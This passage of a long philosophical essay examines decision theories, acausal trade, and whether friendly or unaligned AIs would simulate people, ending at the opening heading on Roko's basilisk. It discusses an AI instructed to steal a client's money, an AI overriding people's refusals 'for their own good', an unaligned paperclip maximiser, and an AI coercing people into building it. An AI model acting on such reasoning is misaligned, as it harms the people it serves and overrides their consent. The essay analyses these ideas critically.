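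Soares also imagines facing Carlsmith in a stag hunt, where two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone. Both men do the same short calculation and hunt the stag. Soares says that the calculation determines what both men do, and that neither man controls the other. Carlsmith answered that he could still imagine feeling in control of a good predictor's choice, and suspected that they would soon be arguing about words.

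If Soares is right, a future AI doesn't need to model Ruth's memories or her chipped mug, only how she decides whether to give. But he also grants that much more influences the choice of someone still wavering between decision theories, including her temperament and the arguments she has just heard. Soares's own procedure is simple because he has made up his mind. Ruth hasn't, so an AI might need to know what she read that morning and how tired she was, and there may be no record of either.

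### Does the argument need an impossible supposition?

FDT is built around this idea of a shared procedure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recommended major revisions, and published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

One of his complaints is that an FDT agent has to ask what would happen if a certain mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. This is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 came to 7337. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false equation, so supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no worked-out account of how to reason from such a supposition.

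Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better in life. In his example Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not at all, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably never have been born. So an FDT agent has the children and is miserable, while a CDT agent doesn't and isn't. (Yudkowsky and Soares could object that they claim an advantage only where the outcome depends on the agent's own behaviour, and here it depends on the father's.)

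He would rather change what agents care about than change decision theory. If each of Carlsmith's machines cared about the other's money as much as its own, a CDT agent would send the million without appealing to shared procedures. This works for twins and for much of human life. It helps less with a distant agent whose aims seem worthless to us, since we would first have to start caring about those aims.

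The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises the related problem of how to tell whether two systems run the same procedure. It quotes an example from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which a foreign calculator works like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. The two calculators compute different things if the foreigners read the minus sign as we do, but the same thing if they use it to mark positive numbers and leave it off negative ones. The wiring is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which description is right.

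An FDT agent treats a shared procedure differently from a mere correlation. Suppose one predictor simulates her and another checks a gene, and the two always make the same predictions. She one-boxes with the first predictor and two-boxes with the second. According to the essay, this is absurd because how the prediction was made can make no difference to the money.

The best reply I know of comes from Soares, who describes a case where refusing to reason like this is fatal. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will then pay him $10,000 from a cash machine there. Once you're in the city, you could apparently save $10,000 by walking off. Soares replies that if the driver misjudged you, you should keep the money on every theory. But if he judged you correctly, people who would walk off never reach the cash machine, because he left them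 in the desert. So when you imagine walking off, you should imagine dying, and paying is the better option. Soares accepts that a critic may call this flatly wrong about what would happen, because you are in the city whatever you do next, and he denies only that he is turning down guaranteed money.

This doesn't supply the missing account of impossible suppositions, but we don't need one for exact copies. Two identical machines with identical inputs will give the same output, and that alone is enough reason for an EDT agent to send the million. The objections are much stronger when the systems differ. An AI might predict Ruth from her letters and from statistics about people like her, using code that has nothing in common with her brain. An FDT agent would have to know whether this counts as running Ruth's procedure, and nobody has an agreed test. An EDT agent could ignore the question, but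 she would have to accept EDT's verdict on the smoking lesion.

### How far can a causal reasoner get?

A CDT agent can often reach the same choices for a different reason, because it may be uncertain which agent it is. Suppose a predictor who is right only 75% of the time tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Someone planning in advance would choose to one-box, which yields $750,000 on average, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing.

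Cooper and colleagues show that a CDT agent in front of the boxes can agree. The real agent exists either way, and the simulation exists only after tails. A thirder therefore gives herself a one in three chance of being the simulation, and a halfer gives herself one in four. For the thirder, one-boxing is ahead by

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

For the halfer it is ahead by $249,250.

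They extend the method to agents who are merely alike. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora decides twice, and a drug makes her forget the first decision. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She resembles Dorothea but is less decisive. Even if Dorothea were certain to cooperate, Theodora would have only a five-in-six chance of cooperating each time.

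Theodora behaves exactly as if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6, though no one is actually being simulated. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were seven Dorotheas, six of them simulated, and she might be any of them. The best policy to choose in advance is to cooperate with a probability of about 88%. A CDT agent who has these beliefs and expects to follow that policy has no reason to depart from it.

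The right beliefs about who she is give her no reason to depart from the best policy, but they might not lead her to it. She would also have no reason to depart from always defecting, or from cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available.

The method also assumes that an agent who supposes she is a simulation still wants the best for the real agent, as Dorothea does. But Carlsmith's AI wants money for whichever machine it turns out to be, so wondering which one it is gives it no causal reason to send the million.

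Cooper and colleagues also describe a problem that no choice of beliefs can fix. A demon gives an agent a bottle of wine, which he has poisoned if he predicted even the slightest chance that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. Her best policy is never to drink.

Now suppose she expects to follow that policy, and asks whether to make an exception.

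- If she is the demon's model of her, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink the wine whether or not it's poisoned.
- If she is the real agent, the demon foresaw that she would abstain, so the wine is safe and drinking it gains her 1.

A CDT agent therefore wants to drink and can't stick to the best policy. This happens because the demon's response jumps from no poison when the agent has no chance of drinking to certain poison when the chance is one in a billion. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such a case no theory of self-locating belief can rescue CDT if the theory meets two modest conditions. The theory must allow that the agent could be any exact copy that may exist, with that copy's power to act, and it must give no credence to situations that can't arise. The method can work when small changes in the agent's policy lead only to small changes in the prediction.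 A simulator who punished the slightest chance of disobedience would be like the demon.

### Agents that can really simulate each other

For some AIs, simulation is an ordinary risk because other people have their source code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to simulate another. In one example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI that could manage the money and earn $50,000, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have told the AI to steal the whole $150,000. Alice expects the AI to steal it, so she declines the offer.

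Bobble then shares some of the code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI and see whether it steals. The game now has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating, while Bobble steals 7% of the time. Stealing has a one in six chance of bringing in $150,000, so it averages $25,000, the same as Bobble earns by being honest. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the programmer charged only $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but Bobble would steal only 1% of the time.

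Simulation doesn't always help. If one side's gain is the other's loss, it benefits only the simulator, and if cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private, both can end up worse off. The results also assume that the simulator has the code, that the simulated AI can't react to being simulated, and that the simulator then does whatever is best for herself. Under that last assumption, Alice hires the AI once she has seen that it's honest, because hiring it is in her interest, but a simulator who has seen Ruth give away $1,000 has no such reason to pay her.

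A second paper, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), describes two AIs that face a single prisoner's dilemma. Before they choose, a device uses their code to simulate them playing and shows them both the result. If the simulated pair has no such device, the simulation doesn't lead the real pair to cooperate. Having watched a simulation, they know they are the real pair, and both defect.

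So the simulated pair also has a device, as does the pair inside *their* simulation, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a chance of, say, 1% of not running each new simulation. The deepest pair acts first, then each pair above acts after watching the pair below, ending with the real pair. Only the real pair's choices determine the payoffs, and every AI, at whatever depth, cares only about those payoffs.

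Suppose that both AIs follow the rule "cooperate unless I have seen the other defect". An AI that has watched 40 simulations knows that there are 40 pairs below it, but not how many are above it or whether it is real. The chance that there are none above it is 1%. (Halfers and thirders agree on this, because at most one pair in the stack has exactly 40 below it.) With Dorothea's payoffs, the AI gains 2 by defecting if it is real. If it is simulated, it loses 1, because every pair above it will see the defection and defect in turn. The expected change from defecting is 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97, so the AI cooperates. This holds as long as the device refuses less than a third of the time.

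Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with no fixed end, with the deepest simulation as the first round. The "folk theorem" for repeated games therefore applies. If simulation is likely enough, any feasible outcome can be stable provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one AI could demand that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains stable. As reassurance, the researchers point out that both sides would have to agree to use the device, and would probably do so only if they expected to gain.

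None of this requires one-boxing or any other disputed view. An AI cooperates because the other AI may literally be watching. But the result doesn't carry over to Ruth and an AI in the distant future. They have no shared device, and Ruth can't read the AI's code. She doesn't know the rules of the game or how often anyone runs simulations, and nobody has asked for her consent. Kovarik and colleagues draw a similar contrast. Their AIs know how the world works and are unsure only of their place in it, whereas a human who discovered she was simulated would have to revise her whole picture of the world.

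### Trading with someone out of reach

Without a device or any contact, two agents would have to rely on acausal trade. Suppose an AI in another galaxy wants crystals to exist, wherever they are, and Ruth wants sick people to get treatment, wherever they are. Ruth could grow crystals here, and the AI could treat patients there. For this to be a trade and not a pair of lucky gifts, four conditions have to hold:

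1. Each can predict what the other will do.
2. Each knows what the other wants.
3. Each can provide something that the other values more than what it gives up.
4. Each acts because it predicts that the other will reciprocate, and would keep its resources if it predicted otherwise.

With good enough information, a superintelligence might predict Ruth's choices and know that she cares about the sick, but Ruth has to guess that it likes crystals. She also has little to offer an agent with a galaxy's resources, except the ability to act on Earth, which it lacks.

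Ruth's main difficulty is meeting the first and fourth conditions together. Suppose she grows crystals because of a hunch that distant AIs reciprocate, and she would have had this hunch whatever they were really like. Then the AI gets its crystals whether or not it treats anyone. A good predictor would see this and keep its resources. The AI has a reason to reciprocate only if Ruth's prediction depends on what it would really do, and she can't run a model of a mind far more capable than her own.

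Ruth could try to get round this by reasoning alone. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent agent would see the benefits of reciprocating. If that argument is sound, the AI will find it too, and her prediction will match its behaviour. But she would have to be able to tell a sound argument about superintelligent minds from a persuasive but mistaken one, and the experts who have tried don't agree. It may help to trade instead with a broad class of agents, about whom she can at least make statistical guesses, though she would still have to know what the class wants on average.

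A simulator could do most of the predicting for her. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a trader would want to simulate our period because it comes just before civilisation can lock in deals. Simulating it would reveal who holds power after human-level AI arrives, what they value and whether they would trade. Even someone who simulated us for entertainment would have this information, and could sell it to neighbours who wanted it for trading.

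A critic in the discussion that followed argued that we can't yet be sure acausal trade is real, because every decision theory we have has serious flaws and the field went half a century before anyone thought of updatelessness. The critic added that whoever simulates us may not believe in acausal trade, may not want anything we have, or may decide the deal isn't worth it. A defender replied that you don't need to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. The defender argued that trade through simulations makes sense even to a CDT agent, that EDT and UDT both seem to favour acausal trade, and that only some powerful agents need to accept one of these theories.

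They also disagreed about free-riding. The critic argued that there may be too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would study a sample and treat the rest according to averages. Each civilisation could then benefit without being generous itself, and the system might collapse. The defender answered that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. A civilisation could then be generous only to those it sees being generous to the civilisations they simulate. This would be stable if everyone did it, but the defender left open whether everyone ever would. Another commenter pointed out that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it, which weakens the inference from entertainment to trade.

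Davidson's claim is plausible for some simulators but too strong as a claim about all of them. Even if it were true of all of them, it wouldn't help Ruth much. The traders want to know about the people who end up in power, and any deal would be with those people, based on their values. Ruth's $1,000 matters to such a deal only if it affects who ends up in power or what those people want. The arrangement doesn't require the simulator to reward her for giving.

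### Betting on evidential decision theory

Ruth may be unsure whether CDT or EDT is right. In 2021 MacAskill and four co-authors proposed the *evidentialist's wager*, an argument that an altruist in this position should usually side with EDT, even if she thinks CDT is more likely. When many other agents make choices correlated with hers, an EDT agent counts the good they do as part of what is at stake, while a CDT agent counts only what she causes herself. The stakes are therefore much higher if EDT is true, and someone who hedges between theories should give more weight to the one with more at stake.

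Suppose that growing crystals costs Ruth 1 unit of medical help. A million distant agents face similar choices, and each could provide 2 units of the help she cares about. On EDT, her growing the crystals makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to do so. The expected gain is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 2, or 20,000 units. If *e* is her credence in EDT, she should grow the crystals when

20,000*e* > 1, that is, when *e* > 0.005%.

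Almost anyone who takes EDT at all seriously would pass that threshold. But the result depends entirely on the 1 percentage point, which was made up. If her choice raises the probability she should assign to each agent helping by only one in ten million, the expected gain is 0.2 units, and even a convinced EDT agent should decline. The figure should also include only the evidence her choice adds to what she already knows. If Ruth knows she is drawn to such schemes, she may already have learned from that most of what she could learn from her choice about people like her. Some agents may also tend to do the opposite of what she does, in which case only the excess of positive over negative correlations counts.

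The wager also depends on how one hedges between decision theories. MacAskill and his co-authors compare the stakes directly, which is natural when both theories value the same outcomes. Someone who follows whichever theory she finds most probable can ignore the million agents if she favours CDT. A selfish person can ignore them too, since helping patients in another galaxy doesn't benefit her. If the number of correlated agents is infinite, the stakes can't be compared without a further rule for comparing infinite amounts of good.

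Even if Ruth accepts the wager, she still has to work out what an EDT agent would do in her place, so she again has to guess what distant agents want. If half of them want crystals and the other half want every crystal destroyed, their preferences cancel out, as those of simulators with opposite tastes did, and she has given up a unit of medical care for crystals and gained nothing.

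## Would a friendly AI run such simulations, and can the chance be estimated?

Ruth can say very little about what distant agents want, but she can say somewhat more about a friendly AI, a hypothetical superintelligence whose goals, by definition, agree with human interests. She can ask what people would want from a machine that could reconstruct their past. The usual suggestions are bringing back the dead, giving people an afterlife, undoing past harms or studying history.

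### What a friendly AI might want

The most detailed plan for such simulations is for resurrecting the dead. Alexey Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* describes an AI that first collects everything that survives from the past, including letters, videos, brain scans and DNA from old graves. It then simulates human history from known starting conditions and steers it towards known outcomes, so that Homer, for example, writes the *Iliad*. It fills gaps in the record with random choices. When a simulated person dies, the AI saves the final state of her mind and moves it to a second simulation, an afterlife that may at first look like the one she expected from her religion. There she gradually learns what has happened to her.

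Turchin proposes simulating everyone at once because this takes fewer resources per person. Simulating one life requires simulating parts of hundreds or thousands of others, and each surviving fact helps to reconstruct many minds. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it.

In a simulation like this, Ruth would notice nothing odd until she died. Her conduct would matter to the AI only as a check on the accuracy of its reconstruction. If the hospital's list of donors survives and Ruth's name is on it, a copy who keeps the $1,000 is inaccurate, and the AI may correct her or start again. The same is true of a copy who gives when Ruth's name is not on the list. The AI wants the copy to do whatever the original Ruth did, which gives her no reason to be more generous than she would have been anyway.

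An AI that only wanted to give people an afterlife wouldn't need to recreate anyone in particular. It could create new people, let them live in a world like ours, and move them somewhere pleasant when they died. Again, Ruth would notice nothing until she died. Those who propose such simulations usually promise the afterlife to everyone, so her $1,000 wouldn't buy her a place. An AI could admit only the generous, but it's hard to call an AI friendly if it shuts people out for failing a test they didn't know they were taking.

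A *rescue simulation* is a rerun of history in which some harm doesn't happen. If a train killed a child in 2026, a later AI couldn't prevent the death, but it could run thousands of simulations in which the train stops in time. The person who raised this possibility online meant it to show that hopes and fears about future superintelligences lead to absurd conclusions. They asked whether you should expect a rescue if something terrible is about to happen to you, and whether, if it has already happened, that is evidence that nobody will ever build a friendly AI.

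One critic replied that even a superintelligence can't change the past. On this view, a child who died stays dead, the simulated survivors are additional children, and a friendly AI might have better uses for its computers. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin tries to avoid this objection by arguing that a person survives as any later mind that remembers being that person, even without a physical link. In his proposal, the AI makes 1,000 copies of a sufferer's next moment, and in each of them the pain is fading. Only one continuation is still in agony, so the sufferer should expect relief with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The AI doesn't know who most past sufferers were, so it would have to do this for every possible person, and Turchin imagines friendly AIs in many universes sharing the work. *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, a forum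 version of the proposal, claims that the AI could do this without creating any new moments of suffering.

Ruth would notice a rescue because the harm would stop, so Turchin's scheme is partly testable. If the scheme were running, the pain would go on in only one of a patient's 1,001 continuations. By the self-sampling reasoning Turchin uses, a patient who is in agony all night therefore has strong evidence that nobody is running it for her. Turchin thinks a sufferer could reasonably give the scheme a 10% to 50% chance of working, which is hard to reconcile with how often hospital patients stay in pain. Ruth's conduct wouldn't affect her chance of rescue, because the AI would be responding only to her pain.

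Historical research is the most ordinary motive. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that large simulations could help researchers study how values change, what consciousness is and why we see no aliens. It also warns against assuming that superintelligent systems will make such simulations obsolete before anyone can run them. An AI studying history would want Ruth to behave as people did in 2026, so it would stay out of sight. Rewarding her for giving would spoil its data.

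So none of these four simulators has much reason to reward Ruth for her generosity, but one that was training minds might. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs the belief that a creator runs our world to train minds for use in its own, much as engineers train robots in software before using them in a factory. In this account, the creator wants humanity to develop, so an AI that believed it would expect a reward for protecting people. The framework has to specify what the creator wants because the belief that one is in a simulation doesn't imply it. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the paper cites, drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that people who might be simulated have some reason to plan less for the future, try harder to be entertaining and worry less about other people.

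### Why it might refuse

Simulating history means recreating its wars and famines. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that if we are simulated, the badness of the world would seem to reflect our makers' cruelty or callous disregard. An AI that was neither cruel nor callous would presumably not have made this world.

Turchin's answer is that the AI would leave out the worst suffering. When pain passes a threshold, the AI switches off the experience and writes its after-effects into the person's mind. He sets the threshold high, at something like dying in flames, so most people would never reach it. Below the threshold, the AI has to trade accuracy against comfort. In his example, someone lies awake all night with toothache and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant, and no record of her decision survives. The AI can simulate the night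 to find out what she would have chosen, or it can spare her the night and choose at random, which may produce a slightly different person.

Another way to reduce the suffering is to make only a few people conscious and have the rest act as if they were. Much of the pain Ruth sees around her would then not be felt by anyone. The patients her $1,000 would help may be among those who feel nothing, so the more considerate she imagines her simulator to be, the less good she should expect her gift to do inside the simulation.

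A friendly AI that is willing to create conscious people could create ones who never suffer, so we would expect it to put more of them in blissful worlds than in worlds like ours. Turchin replies that we don't stop caring for the terminally ill just because the money could produce new, healthy children. We have bonds with people who already exist, and he thinks we have similar obligations to the dead. An AI that brings back one person should also bring back her parents, or she will be lonely, and they will want their own parents, and so on back through history. This argument has some force if the AI is bringing back Ruth's grandmother, provided that a copy of her grandmother really is her grandmother, but it has none if the AI is making up new people, because nobody has bonds with them yet.

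Some of the dead would also have refused to be simulated. Turchin would replace them with characters with no inner life. But he adds that someone who refuses for fear of an evil AI only increases the share of her copies that evil AIs control, so a friendly AI should perhaps not take her refusal literally. This reasoning would let an AI override almost anyone's wishes for her own good, and many people would not call such an AI friendly.

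An AI that only wants information may not need to simulate conscious people. An engineer who tests a car in software doesn't simulate every molecule, and language models can already imitate dead writers without anyone rerunning the writers' lives. Turchin concedes that if an AI can predict states of mind without a simulation, there is no need to simulate all of humanity. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would simulate people for research, but a weaker one to the idea that it would do so to resurrect them, because the aim of resurrection is to produce a conscious person. Even then, the AI might build Ruth's final state of mind directly and let her wake up in the afterlife with memories of a life that no one had simulated. In that case, Ruth in her kitchen would have to be the original.

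### Does a later afterlife make up for the suffering?

The natural reply is that a happy afterlife outweighs everything before it. If Ruth lives for 80 hard years and then for a million happy ones, her existence as a whole is worth having.

But being better off overall doesn't settle whether the AI acted well. A surgeon may cut a patient open because that is how he cures her. If he cut strangers open for no reason and then gave each of them a fortune, he couldn't defend himself by saying they ended up better off. We have to ask whether Ruth could have had the million years without the 80 years.

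If Ruth is one of the made-up people, she clearly could have had the afterlife without the toothache, because the AI could have started her there. The reply works better if the AI is resurrecting her. Perhaps the woman in the afterlife is only Ruth if she has lived through Ruth's life, including the toothache. Turchin accepts this for exact copies, but admits that not everybody would agree to suffer it all again, even with paradise to follow. A friendly AI couldn't ask Ruth in advance, but it might predict her answer and go ahead only if it was yes.

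Even then, the argument justifies simulating her life only once. A second run would put her through the same 80 years without giving her anything new. Turchin does want many versions of people whose records are incomplete, but he proposes spreading them across AIs in many universes, so that each AI needs to run only one history. An AI would need another reason to simulate our century a million times.

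The afterlife might also never arrive, because someone could switch off the simulation before Ruth received her million years. Schwitzgebel thinks that if we are in a simulation, we should take seriously the possibility that it is small or brief.

### Simulators with other motives

An AI that doesn't care about people has fewer reasons to avoid running such simulations. *Our Reality*, a forum post, argues that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximiser, the standard name for an unaligned AI that turns everything it can reach into some product no one else values. As it spreads through space, this AI may meet rivals built by other civilisations. It wants to know how heavily to arm itself and whom it might trade with, so it simulates many planets where intelligent life evolves and watches what sort of superintelligence each one produces.

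This would explain why we live just before the invention of superintelligent AI (if we do), and why our simulator tolerates so much suffering. *Our Reality* predicts that the simulation will end or reset once it is clear either what kind of AI we have built or that we'll never build one. Otherwise, Ruth would notice very little, since the simulator wants people to believe what their unsimulated counterparts believe. Her conduct would matter only if it changed which AI got built. If it didn't, the simulator might not bother to make her conscious, so her consciousness is slight evidence that she isn't in a simulation of this kind.

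An older post, *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, applies the same idea to people who work on AI. About 100 billion humans have lived so far. If you were one of them, chosen at random, being among the first thousand to try to influence the most important event in history would be astonishing. It would be much less astonishing in a simulation designed to study that event, because the simulator would rerun the moments that affect the outcome. The post's author is unsure how to account for the fact that everyone's life contains something exceptional by chance. One commenter illustrated the problem by noting that, given that he is called Alex, the probability that he is called Alex is 1.

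Commenters on both posts also thought the method was wasteful. A simulator that only wants to know what kind of AI humans tend to build could probably find out from a crude model with no conscious people in it. *Our Reality* lists this among the ways it might be wrong, along with the chance that superintelligences can predict one another from game theory alone or are too rare to meet. Others pointed out that a friendly AI spreading through space would also want to know about its neighbours. It might run the same simulations but fake most of the suffering. So Ruth can't conclude from this motive alone that a simulator is unfriendly.

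An AI might also simulate people for entertainment, out of cruelty, or to gain an advantage in bargaining with other AIs, which a later section covers. With so many possible simulators, evidence that Ruth is in a simulation gives her very little information about which one is running it.

Suppose she starts with the credences in the first row below, before considering the suffering in the world. She then discovers a flaw in the laws of physics that is ten times as likely in a simulation as outside one. Finally, she considers the suffering, and judges it to be a fifth as likely under a friendly simulator as under any other simulator or no simulator.

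| | Unsimulated | Friendly simulator | Other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| After finding the flaw | 47.4% | 10.5% | 42.1% |
| After allowing for the suffering | 51.7% | 2.3% | 46.0% |

The flaw makes a friendly simulator about five times as likely as before, but it does the same for unfriendly ones, so the odds against friendliness stay at 4 to 1. The suffering then raises those odds to 20 to 1. At the end, Ruth thinks there is an almost even chance that she is in a simulation, but she is hardly more confident than when she began that she is in a friendly one. To change the odds between friendly and unfriendly simulators, she needs evidence that the two would produce at different rates, such as agony that suddenly stops.

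### Putting numbers on it

The 2% was made up. A more careful estimate would multiply three numbers: the chance that someone builds a friendly AI, the chance that this AI then simulates conscious people of our period, and the number of histories it simulates if it does. The product is the expected number of histories simulated by a friendly AI for each real one.

Nobody has measured any of these, so the ranges are only illustrative. The last two rows give Ruth's credence with and without weighting each possible world by the number of people in it who might be her.

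| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a friendly AI | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| If so, it simulates conscious people of our period | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| If so, number of simulated histories | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected number per real history | 0.00005 | 4 | 250,000 |
| Credence, weighted by observers | 0.005% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Credence, not weighted | 0.0025% | 0.4% | just under 25% |

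The expected number varies by a factor of five billion. The first part of the estimate accounts for a factor of 10, the second for a factor of 500 and the number of histories for a factor of a million. If Ruth weights by observers, her answer therefore depends mostly on the number of histories. If she doesn't, the number of histories changes her answer by only about a factor of two, because in a world where the AI runs any, one simulated history already gives her an even chance of being the copy and a million make it nearly certain. Her answer then depends mostly on whether the AI would simulate conscious people at all, and it can't exceed the 25% chance that it does.

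The reasons behind the numbers also affect one another. If resurrection is the only motive left after the objections, one history may be enough. Replacing 1,000 with 1 in the middle column reduces the expected number to 0.004. The weighted credence then drops from 80% to 0.4% and the unweighted one from 0.4% to 0.2%, so the two ways of counting nearly agree.

The number of histories an AI would simulate depends mainly on how much it would gain from the thousandth that it hadn't already learned from the first 999, and on whether a model without conscious people would work as well. Better evidence about computing power wouldn't narrow the estimate much, because on Bostrom's figures an advanced civilisation would have plenty to spare. Researchers can already start to test whether conscious people are needed by measuring how well statistical models that need little computing power predict what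 real people do. If such models predict well enough, both the chance of conscious simulations and the likely number of them should fall. Laws against creating minds that suffer would also be evidence, at least about what our own civilisation is likely to permit.

The chance of conscious simulations also depends on whether a computer can host a conscious mind. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts on whether and when such minds will exist. Such surveys can set an upper limit on the second factor, since an AI can't simulate a conscious Ruth if no program can be conscious. They are less useful for estimating whether a friendly AI that could run such a simulation would want to.

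Progress in AI safety would raise the first factor, but there is less to gain from it. Doubling the chance of a friendly AI from 20% to 40% would raise the middle column from 80% to 89% with weighting, and from 0.4% to 0.8% without.

The table also leaves out simulators other than friendly AIs. If unaligned AIs run ten such histories for each one that a friendly AI runs, the middle column has 4 friendly and 40 unfriendly histories for every real one. Even with weighting, Ruth's credence in a friendly simulator is then 4/45, or 8.9%. That would be just short of the 9.1% she needs to give away her $1,000 even if every friendly simulator rewarded giving, and the motives above suggest that most wouldn't.

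### Could we raise the chance by building simulations ourselves?

In 2015 someone proposed raising the number of friendly simulations on purpose. The argument combined Newcomb's problem and Bostrom's simulation argument with the theology of John Calvin, who taught that God has already decided whom to save. Nothing a Calvinist does can change that decision, but many have tried to live as the saved would live. One-boxers do something similar when they leave the $1,000 behind although the contents of the other box are already fixed. The argument runs as follows:

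1. Whether we are simulated depends partly on whether civilisations like ours choose to run simulations.
2. What our own civilisation chooses is evidence of what civilisations like ours choose.
3. So if we commit ourselves to building simulations in which everyone who dies goes on to a long and happy afterlife, we should become more confident that we are in one.
4. Most people would like an afterlife, so anyone who thinks like a one-boxer has a reason to make the commitment.

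Two-boxers don't think the commitment would do them any good. But they know that one-boxers might act on the argument, here or in a civilisation that is simulating us, so they too should become a little more confident that they are simulated. The proposer imagined a woman who thinks there is a 1% chance that she is simulated after she first hears Bostrom's argument. Her estimate rises to 4% when she sees people raising money for the project, to 20% when the machines are ready and to 50% when someone turns them on. It reaches 95% if nearly all the simulated worlds go on to build simulations of their own.

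The most persistent critic answered that nothing we do can change whether our world is simulated. The proposer agreed, but compared the project to turning over cards from a shuffled deck, which doesn't change the bottom card but tells you more about what it might be. The comparison is a fair defence of the woman's reasoning when she watches other people build simulations, but it doesn't show that she should help them. Someone who follows causal decision theory can treat the fundraising as evidence and still think it pointless to contribute just to get more evidence.

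An earlier thread, *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, turns this disagreement into a game. A selfish player chooses between two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 copies of her who face what looks like the same choice. The original gets $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim", while each copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim".

A CDT agent presses "sim" because it earns her a dollar more whether she is the original or a copy. But if she presses it, she is almost certainly a copy and can expect only (10 + 1,000 × 2)/1,001, or about $2.01. If she presses "not sim", she must be the original and will get $9, so a selfish EDT agent presses "not sim". If the prize for copies is an afterlife, the incentives reverse, and an EDT agent wants to learn that she is a copy.

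One commenter in the earlier thread had already suggested committing to run simulations with afterlives. Another compared this to destroying the evidence for global warming, which would make everyone expect fewer disasters without preventing any. The comparison holds for the people who build the first simulations, since the project doesn't improve their own prospects. But it overlooks the simulated copies, who wouldn't exist without the project and would get the afterlife.

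The copies would also have to suffer, because to keep them from guessing where they are, the builders would have to include all the miseries of our world, even those they could easily have left out. The commenter who made the suggestion called this by far the strongest argument he knew against it, but noted that it was a moral objection and did not affect the decision theory. The surgeon's problem applies here too, because the builders would be making people suffer partly to feel better about their own deaths.

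A further objection is that if such simulations were common, we should expect to be in the afterlife already. If each copy spends 80 years on Earth and 80,000 in the afterlife, only one in 1,001 of her years comes before her death. If she reasons as though she were living through a randomly chosen one of those years, she should be surprised that she hasn't died yet. But she can disregard this if she compares herself only with people who have exactly the same evidence, since she already knows that she hasn't died.

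Thomas raises a different problem, even for those who accept everything so far. Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene both claim that if you found a laboratory running vast numbers of simulated worlds, or were about to run them yourself, you should become confident that you were simulated. Thomas argues that the discovery could instead be evidence that you are not simulated, because most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations.

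In his example, which illustrates a point by the philosopher Peter Lewis, the real world runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more, which run none. About 99% of the 10,101 worlds therefore contain no simulations. If every world has the same population, the odds that you are simulated start at 10,100 to 1. If you then find the laboratory, the odds fall to 100 to 1, because only the 101 worlds that run simulations have one, and 100 of those are simulated. If the first 100 simulated worlds had run no simulations themselves, only the real world would have a laboratory, and finding it would prove that you were not simulated.

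You might object that you can't see inside the laboratory's computers and know only that they *appear* to be running simulations. Thomas replies that this appearance is evidence that you are simulated only if it is more likely inside a simulation than outside one, and he sees no reason why it should be. He makes an exception for the case where the laboratory is running exact duplicates of you, because you are then in Dr Evil's position and have to wonder whether you are one of them.

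The afterlife project therefore works only if the copies also build simulations, or at least think they do. If every simulated world runs 100 more, the third generation has a million worlds, and at some depth the builders must either stop or fake the machines. They could avoid this by ending each simulated history before its inhabitants switch their machines on. Fundraising would still be weak evidence of an afterlife, because copies can raise funds too. But when the machines came on, the woman's credence would fall to zero instead of rising from 20% to 50% as it was supposed to, since only an unsimulated civilisation would get that far.

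## Can an AI that does not exist yet threaten people into building it?

The afterlife project would motivate people with a reward. In a much better-known argument, which Roko posted on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, an AI would punish people who foresaw it and didn't do enough to help. Roko thought that even a friendly AI might do this. Other users later named the argument "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because on Roko's reasoning, reading the argument put you in danger.

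### Roko's argument

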